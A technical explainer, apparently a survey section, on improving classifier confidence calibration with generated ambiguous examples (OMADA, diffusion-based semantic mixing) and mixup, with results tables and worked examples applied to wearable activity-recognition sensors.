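Soft labels remove the incentive to keep enlarging margins, and Valdenegro-Toro notes that they improved calibration in earlier work. If a generated window is labeled 0.7 walking and 0.3 running, the loss is lowest at a margin of only 0.85. Label smoothing also softens labels, but by the same amount for clear and ambiguous windows.

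A network can also learn uncertainty from hard labels, which name a single class. If 70 of 100 similar windows are labelled walking and 30 running, the total loss is lowest when the network gives all of them a 0.7 probability of walking. But a large network may learn the label of each window separately, especially if the windows are few and far apart. Generated examples could fill the gaps between them.

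### How OMADA works

Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019), in *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*, proposed a method called OMADA, which works in six steps:

1. Train an encoder, which turns an image into a shorter list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. A third network learns to tell decoded images from real ones, and the decoder learns to fool it.
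2. Along with these, train a latent classifier to predict the class from the code. This gathers the codes of each class into clusters.
3. Take the code $z$ of a training image and choose another class as the target. Change the code in 1,000 small steps to make the latent classifier favour the target.
4. Decode points along this path into images.
5. Label each image with the latent classifier's probabilities at that point.
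6. Train a separate image classifier on batches that are half real images with hard labels and half generated images with soft labels.

In the third step, the method looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$-\log C_{\text{target}}(z + \delta)$$

where $C_{\text{target}}$ is the latent classifier's probability for the target class. This loss is high wherever the latent classifier is confident in some other class, so the path tends to run between clusters. In an example with handwritten digits, the path from a 0 to a 1 went around the cluster of 3s. If a path does pass near a third class, the soft label includes it, whereas the labels in mixup, OMADA's main rival, name only the two classes being blended.

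Applied to the wrist classifier, a path from walking to running might pass through a slow jog with a label of 0.5 for each.

The realism of the images depends on the decoder. Patel and colleagues set no limit on $\delta$ because they expect the decoder to turn any code into a realistic image. But the codes used to train it follow a standard normal distribution, so almost every coordinate lies between −3 and 3. A thousand steps of 0.01 could move a coordinate by as much as 10. Stutz and colleagues kept their coordinates between −2 and 2, and their generators still did not always stay on the true manifold.

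Their results also show that the benefit depends on the quality of the generator. Training on misleading on-manifold images improved test accuracy considerably for the letters, helped less with handwritten characters and did little for pictures of clothing, which the generator imitated less well. Replacing the generator with worst-case rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size restored the benefit. People working with sensors also know some such transformations, like the rotation of a strap, and can use them without training a generator.

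### Calibration on clean images

Patel and colleagues measured calibration with the adaptive calibration error (ACE). It sorts predictions by confidence, divides them into $R$ groups of equal size and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{acc}(r) - \text{conf}(r)\bigr|$$

ECE usually uses bins of equal width instead, so values of the two measures are not interchangeable. The table gives results on clean CIFAR-10 test images for two architectures, averaged over five training runs. None of the networks was trained with the usual random crops and flips. "Along the path" is OMADA's default way of choosing images, and "most ambiguous" favours points where the latent classifier is least certain.

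| Generated images | Labels | DenseNet ACE | DenseNet accuracy | Wide ResNet ACE | Wide ResNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0319 | 92.8% | 0.0341 | 91.6% |
| Along the path | Soft | 0.0138 | 94.5% | 0.0208 | 95.8% |
| Along the path | Hard | 0.0058 | 93.7% | 0.0172 | 95.2% |
| Along the path | Uniform | 0.0260 | 93.9% | 0.0274 | 95.4% |
| Most ambiguous | Soft | 0.0273 | 95.0% | 0.0207 | 96.0% |
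| Most ambiguous | Hard | 0.0281 | 94.3% | 0.0222 | 95.9% |

OMADA cut DenseNet's calibration error by more than half and raised its accuracy by almost two points. Among the training methods compared, it also had the lowest ACE when all used crops and flips. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling an ordinary network usually worked better than OMADA alone, and combining the two worked best. On CIFAR-100, OMADA alone often matched or beat temperature scaling.

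The published averages do not show whether the improvement came from lower confidence. As with ECE, accuracy plus ACE is the highest possible mean confidence, which the network reaches if it is overconfident in every group. For DenseNet, this limit was 96.0% without OMADA and 95.9% with it. If both networks were overconfident in every group, mean confidence hardly changed and ACE fell because accuracy rose. If the OMADA network was instead underconfident in every group, its mean confidence was 93.2%.

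More ambiguous images did not always improve calibration, although choosing the most ambiguous ones should reduce calibration error the most if a shortage of ambiguous examples caused the overconfidence. On DenseNet, this choice gave an ACE of 0.0273, almost as high as with no generated images. On Wide ResNet, it made practically no difference.

### Whether the soft labels are right

Replacing each soft label with a hard label for its most probable class lowered DenseNet's calibration error further, from 0.0138 to 0.0058, and also lowered Wide ResNet's. This fits poorly with the idea that soft labels teach the network to be uncertain. Patel and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous images may be enough to improve confidence without soft labels. One possible reason is that nearly identical images on either side of a class boundary get different labels, and a network that cannot tell them apart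 minimizes its loss by predicting with intermediate confidence.

The labels still matter. Accuracy was lower with hard labels, and giving every generated image the same probability for all ten classes removed most of the gain in calibration. Soft labels did slightly better than hard ones with the most ambiguous images.

None of these comparisons tests whether the soft labels match the real ambiguity of the images. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) tested this in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, using an existing set of ambiguous digits. The set's creators had blended the latent codes of two digits, decoded the result and used another network's probabilities to label it. Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, with about six people per image. The most popular human answer differed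 from the original label for about 33% of the generated images, compared with about 3% of ordinary handwritten digits.

They then trained small networks on different labels for the same generated images and compared the predictions with the human answers. The last column of the table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network's probabilities equal the human ones and grows as they move apart:

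$$D = \sum_k P_{\text{human}}(k)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}(k)}{P_{\text{model}}(k)}$$

The results are for LeNet, a small convolutional network.

| Training labels | Accuracy, people agreed | Accuracy, people disagreed | Divergence, people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a network | 77.7% | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Human majority, hard | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human, soft | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.48 |

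Human soft labels worked best, but hard labels with the right class worked better than soft labels from a network, so inaccurate soft labels can do more harm than correct hard ones. The networks trained on generated labels also showed almost no tendency to be less confident where people were unsure. Scoring against human answers favours training on them, though human judgement is a reasonable standard for handwritten digits. The experiment covers one generation method, and OMADA's labels come from a different kind of classifier, so their error rate may differ.

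*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) defines the right target for an ambiguous input as the probability that a randomly chosen expert would give it each label. This target suits an unclear X-ray better than an accelerometer trace, which people read poorly. A better target for sensor data is the share of each activity among real windows that look the same. An engineer could estimate this for a generated window by counting the labels of similar real ones, but there may be few to count, since the window was generated to make up for a shortage of them.

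### Semantic mixing

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao et al., 2025) introduces a successor to this approach called calibration-aware semantic mixing (CSM). CSM uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model normally receives one class to draw, but CSM gives it a mixture, such as 60% cat and 40% dog. It then generates a series of images from the same starting noise, shifting the mixture from one class to the other. The layout stays similar while the animal changes.

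A 60% setting does not guarantee an image that is 60% cat, because the change from one class to the other may be sudden. Luo and colleagues therefore compute new labels with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Let $E$ be CLIP's features for the generated image, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be typical features for the two classes. The image's position between the classes is

$$\lambda_E = \frac{(E - P_j)\cdot(P_i - P_j)}{\|P_i - P_j\|^2}$$

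which is 0 at $P_j$ and 1 at $P_i$. The probability of class $i$ in the soft label is then

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\lambda_E - 1/2)}}$$

where $s$ sets how sharp the labels are. The network learns from real images with the usual loss and from generated ones with a squared error.

The table shows the effect of the labels for ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-100 images.

| Generated images added | Labels | Accuracy | ECE |
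|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.8% | 13.6% |
| One class each | Hard | 79.2% | 10.8% |
| Mixed | Mixture given to the diffusion model | 78.9% | 5.2% |
| Mixed | CLIP's probabilities for all classes | 66.6% | 52.8% |
| Mixed | New labels described above | 78.8% | 1.3% |

With the same kind of mixed images, the new labels reduced ECE from 5.2% to 1.3%. Using CLIP's probabilities directly gave a much worse ECE of 52.8%. This was larger than the error rate of 33.4%, so the network must have been mostly underconfident. These results support soft labels more strongly than OMADA's do. They do not contradict OMADA's results for hard labels, because the hard-labelled images here show one class each, whereas OMADA's were ambiguous.

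The low ECE is also weaker evidence of correct labels than it seems. Luo and colleagues used validation data to choose $s$, which was 4.0 for CIFAR-10 and 2.3 for CIFAR-100. An image at $P_i$ therefore gets a probability of 0.88 for its class in CIFAR-10 and 0.76 in CIFAR-100. Raising $s$ made the network more overconfident and lowering it made the network more underconfident, so $s$ works partly like a temperature. Temperature scaling alone cut the ECE of the network trained without generated images from 13.6% to 2.9%.

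CSM also uses more images per round than standard training does. With the amount of data per round held equal on CIFAR-10, its ECE was 0.91%, still well below the 3.75% of standard training. However, another method reached 0.76% without generated images.

### From clean images to corrupted signals

Patel and colleagues also tested how confident their CIFAR-10 networks were on unfamiliar inputs by giving them photographs of house numbers. The networks had learned ten classes of animals and vehicles, so every answer was wrong and the ideal confidence was 0.10.

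| Generated images | Labels | DenseNet confidence | Wide ResNet confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.740 | 0.722 |
| Along the path | Soft | 0.680 | 0.744 |
| Most ambiguous | Soft | 0.555 | 0.503 |
| Along the path | Uniform | 0.392 | 0.434 |

The default version of OMADA barely changed confidence on house numbers, and the slight rise for Wide ResNet could be due to chance. Training on the most ambiguous images helped more here, although it had done little for DenseNet's calibration on clean images, so the best training set depended on the purpose. CSM's results were also uneven. A CIFAR-10 network trained with CSM was better than all the compared methods at telling CIFAR-100 images from familiar ones, but a CIFAR-100 network trained with CSM was slightly worse than one trained with mixup at detecting Tiny-ImageNet images.

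Images of house numbers are real photographs of unfamiliar things, whereas a corrupted sensor window usually shows a familiar activity that the fault has moved slightly off the manifold. Patel and colleagues left slightly off-manifold inputs, including unseen corruptions, to future work.

On-manifold samples may not be enough to make a classifier robust to sensor faults. Suppose a classifier has the margin $4x_1 + w x_2$, where $x_1$ is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and $x_2$ is zero in every real window. A good generator also produces windows with $x_2 = 0$, so $w$ has no effect on the training loss, regardless of how many examples the generator adds or how they are labelled. The weight stays near its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. If $w$ is 0.8 and a fault raises $x_2$ to 10, the margin for the lower class goes from −4 to +4, and the network gives the wrong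 answer with a confidence of 0.98. Training on noisy copies would push $w$ towards zero, because $x_2$ varies in them.

Stutz and colleagues found something similar in images. As they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, networks made fewer mistakes on both clean images and on-manifold adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial attacks, which leave the manifold, succeeded about as often as before. This is only indirect evidence about a noisy sensor, because attackers choose the most harmful direction, which random noise rarely hits, and the study counted errors without measuring confidence.

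On-manifold samples could be more useful for faults that make one activity resemble another. For example, a loss of gain weakens a running signal and makes it more like walking. The weakened signal may pass through the same region as a generated path between the two activities. A network trained to make less confident predictions in that region might then be less confident when it misclassifies running as walking.

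### Generated sensor signals

Testing this on wearables would require realistic synthetic signals. Most wearable movement sensors are inertial measurement units (IMUs), which combine an accelerometer with a gyroscope. In *Coverage-Aware Virtual IMU Augmentation for Low-Resource Human Activity Recognition*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated IMU signals by simulating body movement. They selected windows of real sensor data that were very different from one another or in sparsely covered regions, and described each window's activity, tempo, intensity and regularity in words. One program turned the description into a three-dimensional movement, and another calculated what an ideal sensor on the moving body would record.

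They generated 20 candidates for each selected window and kept those that a network classified as the intended activity and placed close to the original window in its feature space. Less reliable candidates got a lower weight in training. The table shows the change in macro F1, in percentage points, compared with training on the real windows alone. All test windows came from people not in the training data.

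| Share of labelled real data used | USC-HAD | PAMAP2 | RealWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +32.3 | +31.2 | +24.3 |
| 10% | +15.0 | +19.0 | +4.9 |
| 20% | +6.8 | +14.4 | +1.6 |
| 50% | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The virtual signals helped a great deal when real data were scarce, but not at all once half of the labelled data were available. Augmentation with simple rotations, noise and offsets was the strongest competing method in seven of nine comparisons across datasets and networks.

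Gao and colleagues measured F1 and accuracy but not calibration. Their method would also be a poor test of OMADA's idea, because it is more likely to keep candidates that a classifier confidently assigns to one activity, and so tends to discard ambiguous ones. The simulated sensor has no noise or bias and never slips on the wrist, so training on its signals does not prepare a network for those faults.

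A less suitable generator can lower accuracy. *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (2026) tested CTGAN, a generator designed for tables, on six people in turn, each time fitting it only to data from the other participants. CTGAN lowered the accuracy of every classifier by between 0.1 and 5.5 points, while the effect of simple changes such as added jitter and time-warping ranged from a 0.1-point loss to a 0.7-point gain. CTGAN treats each time step as a separate row, so it loses the connection between one reading and the next. A statistical test distinguished the synthetic data from the real data in all 294 feature comparisons, so CTGAN's samples were off the manifold.

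Other generators keep more of the structure of movement. *VSMP-IMU* (2026) uses video to describe which body parts move, in what order and how, and then generates sensor signals from that description. *Motion Capture is Not the Target Domain* (2026) lists earlier studies in which synthetic signals improved activity recognition, mainly when data were scarce or some activities were rare. Better recognition does not show whether the networks' confidence became more accurate.

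*Challenges and Limitations of Generative AI in Synthesizing Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) compares networks trained on real data, synthetic data or both, always testing them on real data. Computing expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL) from the same predictions would take little extra work. Corrupting the real test windows would show whether any improvement from synthetic data lasts once the signals leave the manifold.

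## Mixup and its effect on confidence

Mixup averages pairs of real windows and their labels, which adds very little to the training time. Unlike generating realistic ambiguous signals, it does not require a good generative model, which an engineer may not have for a given sensor. Tests on clean images show that mixup can correct overconfidence but often overcorrects, making the network underconfident.

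### Mixing two windows

Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be two training windows with one-hot labels $y_i$ and $y_j$. Mixup creates a new window and a soft label:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The training program draws it from a Beta distribution with density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mixing. At $\alpha = 1$, every weight is equally likely. With a smaller $\alpha$, most weights fall near 0 or 1, so the new window is almost a copy of one original. With a large $\alpha$, most weights fall near one half.

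Each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of windows and shuffles a copy of it, which gives every window a partner.
2. It draws a mixing weight, often one for the whole batch.
3. It mixes each window with its partner, and their labels in the same proportion.
4. It computes the loss against the mixed labels and adjusts the network.

With the usual loss, the last step is the same as averaging the losses for the two original labels with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

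The table mixes four invented readings from a walking window with four from a running window, using $\lambda = 0.7$.

| Window | Readings (g) | Walking | Running | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running | 1.0, −0.8, 1.2, −1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.44, 0.04, 0.43, −0.51 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the network predicts walking with a confidence of 0.95 and assigns nearly all the remaining probability to running, its loss on the mixed window is about 0.95. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network assigns 0.7 to walking and 0.3 to running.

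### Why confidence falls

When the two windows belong to different classes, the larger label share is $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$. For a uniform mixing weight, its average is

$$\int_0^1 \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)\,d\lambda = 2\int_{1/2}^{1}\lambda\,d\lambda = 0.75$$

With mixup, the average target for these pairs is therefore 0.75, compared with 1 in ordinary training, which discourages fully confident predictions. Other values of $\alpha$ give the following targets.

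| $\alpha$ | Average larger share | Pairs with a larger share above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1% |

*Pushing Boundaries* (2024) describes the mixing weight as a gauge for the network's probabilities.

The network's confidence on real windows differs from the average target because real windows are unmixed. Consider again the classifier with one input number, with clean readings at exactly −1 and +1. Ordinary training would keep enlarging its margin without limit. Under mixup with a uniform mixing weight, half of the random pairs come from the same class and stay at −1 or +1, while the others spread evenly between the two. Among margins proportional to $x$, the loss is then lowest at about $3.5x$. This gives clean readings a confidence of 0.97, which is well above the average target of 0.75 but slightly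 too low for a classifier that is always right.

### The original calibration claim

Mixup's inventors wanted higher accuracy, while Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) examined its effect on confidence in *On Mixup Training*. They trained several architectures on five image datasets, including ImageNet, and on three text datasets, where they mixed word embeddings. They compared mixup with ordinary training, label smoothing and a penalty on confident outputs.

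The table gives their results for an 18-layer ResNet on clean test images. The weaker mixing used an $\alpha$ of 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, weaker | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
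| Label smoothing | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |

Weaker mixing improved both accuracy and ECE, though the fall in ECE on CIFAR-10 was small and the researchers chose the $\alpha$ that performed best. At $\alpha = 1$, the network kept most of the gain in accuracy but became underconfident, and its ECE was several times higher than with weaker mixing. Across their experiments, an $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4 usually gave the best calibration. The benefit also lasted when they extended training to 1,000 epochs.

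Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether mixup improves calibration simply by supplying more varied images. They mixed the images but gave each mixed image the hard label of whichever original contributed more. This did not bring the calibration benefit of full mixup, so they concluded that hard labels contribute to overconfidence.

Later results make that conclusion less general. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2025), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, tested a similar inputs-only version on a 34-layer ResNet. At $\alpha = 1$ on clean CIFAR-10 images, it lowered ECE from 3.7% to 1.9%, while full mixup raised it to 12.3%. On CIFAR-100, mixing only the inputs lowered ECE from 13.0% to between 8% and 11%, while full mixup reached 3.1% at its best setting. Varied inputs can therefore help without soft labels, as the hard-labelled images did in OMADA, but soft labels have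 a much stronger effect on confidence. Whether that stronger effect is desirable depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise be.

### When lower confidence is the right correction

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, worked this out for a simplified classifier. Each input has $p$ numbers. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs scatter around $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. From $n$ training examples with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the classifier estimates the centre as

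$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

It then computes its confidence as if this estimate were exact:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|\hat{\theta}^{\top}x|/\sigma^2}}$$

The estimate contains random error in each of its $p$ coordinates. These errors make $\hat{\theta}$ longer without pointing it in a more useful direction, so the margins come out too large by a factor of about

$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n\,\|\theta^*\|^2}$$

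Mixup shortens the estimate. Averaging the product of mixed input and mixed label over all pairs multiplies $\hat{\theta}$ by almost exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\bigr] = \frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}$$

which is two thirds for a uniform mixing weight. Suppose $\theta^*$ has length $\sigma$. With half as many input numbers as training examples, the margins are 1.5 times too large, and uniform mixing corrects them. With 100 times as many examples as input numbers, the margins are only 1% too large, and the same mixing leaves them about a third too small.

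Zhang and colleagues proved that, for large $n$ and $p$, a suitable mixing distribution lowers ECE if $p$ is comparable to $n$, but any fixed amount of mixing raises ECE if $p$ is small enough relative to $n$. If the classes are far enough apart, the benefit of a little mixing also grows with $p/n$. The theorems assume a known variance and a classifier that computes one average, which is far simpler than training a deep network. Zhang and colleagues also extended the analysis to data generated by applying a nonlinear function to Gaussian variables.

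Their experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 support this, as mixup lowered ECE most in wide or deep networks. If the pattern holds for sensor data, mixup should help a compact network trained on millions of windows less than a large network trained on a few thousand, and strong mixing could easily make the compact network underconfident.

### Choosing the mixing strength

Experiments confirm that the best mixup strength depends on the data. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, trained a wide ResNet with six values of $\alpha$ on three image datasets. The table gives the ECE on clean test images, in percent.

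| $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 6.38 | 21.63 | 3.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 8.48 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 3.38 | 2.64 | 6.92 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 3.97 | 9.36 |
| 0.8 | 10.22 | 6.12 | 11.46 |
| 1.0 | 9.93 | 6.43 | 13.22 |
| 2.0 | 12.50 | 8.64 | 13.13 |

On CIFAR-100, where ordinary training left the network badly overconfident, every mixup strength tested improved calibration. On SVHN, an $\alpha$ of only 0.3 doubled the calibration error. The setting with the best accuracy can also have the worst calibration, as $\alpha = 2$ did on CIFAR-10.

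A value of $\alpha$ that worked in one paper may fail in another, even on the same images. At $\alpha = 0.4$, Hu and colleagues measured an ECE of 11.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images, while Thulasidasan and colleagues reported 1.9% with a different 18-layer ResNet. Hu and colleagues lowered their ECE to 2.9% with their own method, which trains for the worst data distribution within a small distance of the mixed data.

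ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, so an engineer who tries several mixup strengths should also record mean confidence minus accuracy, as *ADC-RANet* (2026) does. The paper concerns image networks that save computation by using an early layer's prediction when its confidence is high enough. Overconfidence makes these networks stop too soon, and ADC-RANet uses plain mixup to reduce it.

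### Mixup and temperature scaling

In the classifier of Zhang and colleagues, mixup does little except shrink the margins. Temperature scaling can also shrink them, using a factor fitted to the data. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether mixup still helps after temperature scaling. They trained ResNets of four sizes on four image datasets with three values of $\alpha$. Mixup gave a lower ECE than ordinary training in nearly 60% of cases before temperature scaling, but a higher ECE in nearly 82% of cases after it.

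The table shows their results for a 110-layer ResNet on clean images. Each cell gives ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | No mixup | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.43 → 0.75 | 2.46 → 1.08 | 8.04 → 1.28 | 13.8 → 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.78 → 0.83 | 2.55 → 1.08 | 6.55 → 0.95 | 10.5 → 0.83 |
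| CIFAR-100 | 11.9 → 2.64 | 5.95 → 1.37 | 3.91 → 3.21 | 7.50 → 3.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.7 → 1.36 | 9.76 → 1.55 | 2.16 → 1.52 | 4.98 → 2.26 |

On all four datasets, an ordinary network with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than any mixup network without it. When both had temperature scaling, their ECEs differed by less than one percentage point, except on CIFAR-100 at $\alpha = 0.1$, where mixup's was 1.3 points lower. The harm from mixup is thus frequent but small. On clean data, an engineer who can fit a temperature therefore does not need mixup to fix calibration, though mixup may still be worth using for accuracy.

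Wang and colleagues trace the harm to the labels. Call the window that contributes more the main one, and let $\bar\lambda$ be its average share. Averaged over all possible partners, its label becomes

$$\bar{y} + \bar\lambda\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average label of the training set. For three equally common activities and $\bar\lambda = 0.75$, a walking window's target is 0.83 for walking and 0.083 for each of the others. This is the same as label smoothing. A single temperature can raise all the confidences again, but it cannot restore differences between clear and doubtful windows that training has flattened.

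To check this, the researchers tested label mixing and input mixing separately. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, mixing only the labels raised the average ECE after temperature scaling by 0.78 points. Mixing only the inputs lowered it by 0.21 points but raised accuracy by just 0.64 points, against 1.53 for full mixup at $\alpha = 1$.

Their remedy, called mixup inference in training, keeps the mixed inputs but goes back to hard labels. The program mixes the same two windows twice, with different weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If the network's scores $f$ change in proportion to the mixture, the score for the first original window is

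$$\hat{f}(x_i) = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\,f(\tilde{x}_1) - (1-\lambda_1)\,f(\tilde{x}_2)}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

For example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, walking might score 2.4 higher than running in one mixture and 2.4 lower in the other. The formula then recovers scores for the walking window in which walking is 4 higher than running, and the matching formula for its partner recovers scores in which walking is 4 lower. The program compares these recovered scores with the original hard labels. Real networks are not exactly linear, so Wang and colleagues keep the two weights far apart to reduce the error in the recovered scores.

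The version that applies this step in several layers raised accuracy over ordinary training by 0.4 to 3.4 points, depending on the dataset. After temperature scaling, its average ECE was slightly lower on all four datasets. But hard labels bring back the original overconfidence, so the method still depends on temperature scaling. In the 2025 tests by Ni and colleagues, a simpler version without temperature scaling had an ECE of 11% to 14% on CIFAR-100, higher than plain mixup's at every strength.

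It also nearly doubles the training time, according to *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which proposes using mixup only to train the layers that extract features. The program then freezes those layers and trains a new final part on unmixed images while switching off randomly chosen connections. Averaged over several architectures, this lowered mixup's ECE from 2.4% to 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.9% to 3.3% on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in accuracy. The method increased the training time by about 5%.

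### Mixup in an ensemble

Ensembles also improve calibration, but training their members with mixup can make it worse. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested this combination with three kinds of ensemble on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Mixup raised the accuracy of all three but worsened their calibration.

Averaging probabilities can only lower confidence or leave it unchanged. If one network gives walking 0.8 and another gives it 0.4, with running getting the rest, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, but the ensemble's confidence is only 0.6. In general, for $M$ networks,

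$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy. This helps when the ensemble's members are overconfident, but mixup may already have made them underconfident, in which case averaging widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Wen and colleagues fixed this by adjusting mixup for each class. After every pass through the training data, their program compares accuracy with confidence on validation images and applies mixup only to the classes in which the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes but to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. On ImageNet, plain mixup raised the accuracy of a four-member ensemble from 77.0% to 77.5% and its ECE from 2.0% to 2.1%. The adjusted version reached 77.4% accuracy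 and 1.5% ECE.

### Manifold intrusion

Lowering $\alpha$ or fitting a temperature does not help if the mixed label is simply wrong. Manifold intrusion occurs when a mixed example looks like a real member of a class that its label does not name. Movement signals are prone to this because they repeat. Suppose two walking windows have the same rhythm and a swing of 0.4 g, but one starts half a cycle later:

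$$x_i(t) = 0.4\sin(\omega t), \qquad x_j(t) = 0.4\sin(\omega t + \pi) = -0.4\sin(\omega t)$$

The mixed window is $0.4(2\lambda - 1)\sin(\omega t)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the peaks of one window cancel the troughs of the other, leaving only the constant reading from gravity. The signal looks like standing, but mixup labels it walking with probability 1 because both original windows are walking. The network is then trained to give different labels to this window and to real standing windows that look the same.

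Two walking windows rarely cancel completely. If the starting points are random and the mixing weight is uniform, the share of walking pairs that keep at most a fraction $a$ of their swing is $1 - \sqrt{1 - a^2}$. The swing shrinks to 0.02 g or less, the variation of a quiet standing window, in about 1 pair in 800, but 13% of pairs lose at least half of their swing. Real steps vary in timing and shape, so they cancel less exactly.

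Intrusion can also occur when a mixture of two classes resembles a third. If acceleration swings by 1.2 g during running, a mixture of one third running and two thirds standing swings by 0.4 g. This is as much as walking, but the label gives walking no probability. The intrusion is only partial because the mixture's faster rhythm still distinguishes it from real walking.

Bouniot and colleagues demonstrated intrusion with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The average of two points from one crescent can lie in the other, just as the average of two walking windows can resemble a standing window. Mixup lowered accuracy on this task from 97% to 87%. The researchers also proved a lower bound on the probability that a mixed label is wrong. The bound rises with the distance between the classes and is highest when the two points are mixed equally.

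Their method therefore mixes similar examples more strongly. For each pair, it draws the mixing weight from a Beta distribution with its own strength:

$$\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d-1}{2\,\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between the network's features for the two examples, divided by the average for the batch. With the default settings of $\tau_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}} = 0.25$, a pair at the average distance gets a uniform mixing weight. At half that squared distance, $\tau$ is about 55, so the method mixes the two almost equally. At 1.5 times the average, $\tau$ is 0.018, and the larger share averages 0.99.

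The table gives results for a 101-layer ResNet on clean CIFAR-100 images.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3% | 14.3% | 1.8% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| Manifold mixup | 77.8% | 5.3% | 3.1% |
| Mixup inference in training | 77.2% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Similarity-adapted mixup | 78.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Similarity-adapted mixup was the only mixing method in the table that beat ordinary training after temperature scaling. It did so on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet too, although its ECE on CIFAR-10 before scaling was no better than plain mixup's.

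The method could backfire on the walking windows. A good activity classifier gives them nearly the same features wherever they start in the stride, so the method would mix them almost equally, which is when they cancel. Measuring distance between the raw signals would avoid this, because the two windows are far apart when compared reading by reading. An engineer could also shift one window in time to line up the steps before mixing.

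Manifold mixup takes a different approach and mixes inside the network. Both windows pass separately through the first few layers, $g$, and the program mixes the results:

$$\tilde{h} = \lambda\,g(x_i) + (1-\lambda)\,g(x_j)$$

The remaining layers turn $\tilde{h}$ into class scores, and the label is mixed as before. If the first layers have reduced each walking window to features such as a swing of 0.4 g and two steps a second, mixing leaves those features unchanged and nothing cancels. But early layers often preserve the timing of each peak, so mixing just after them may still blur the signal.

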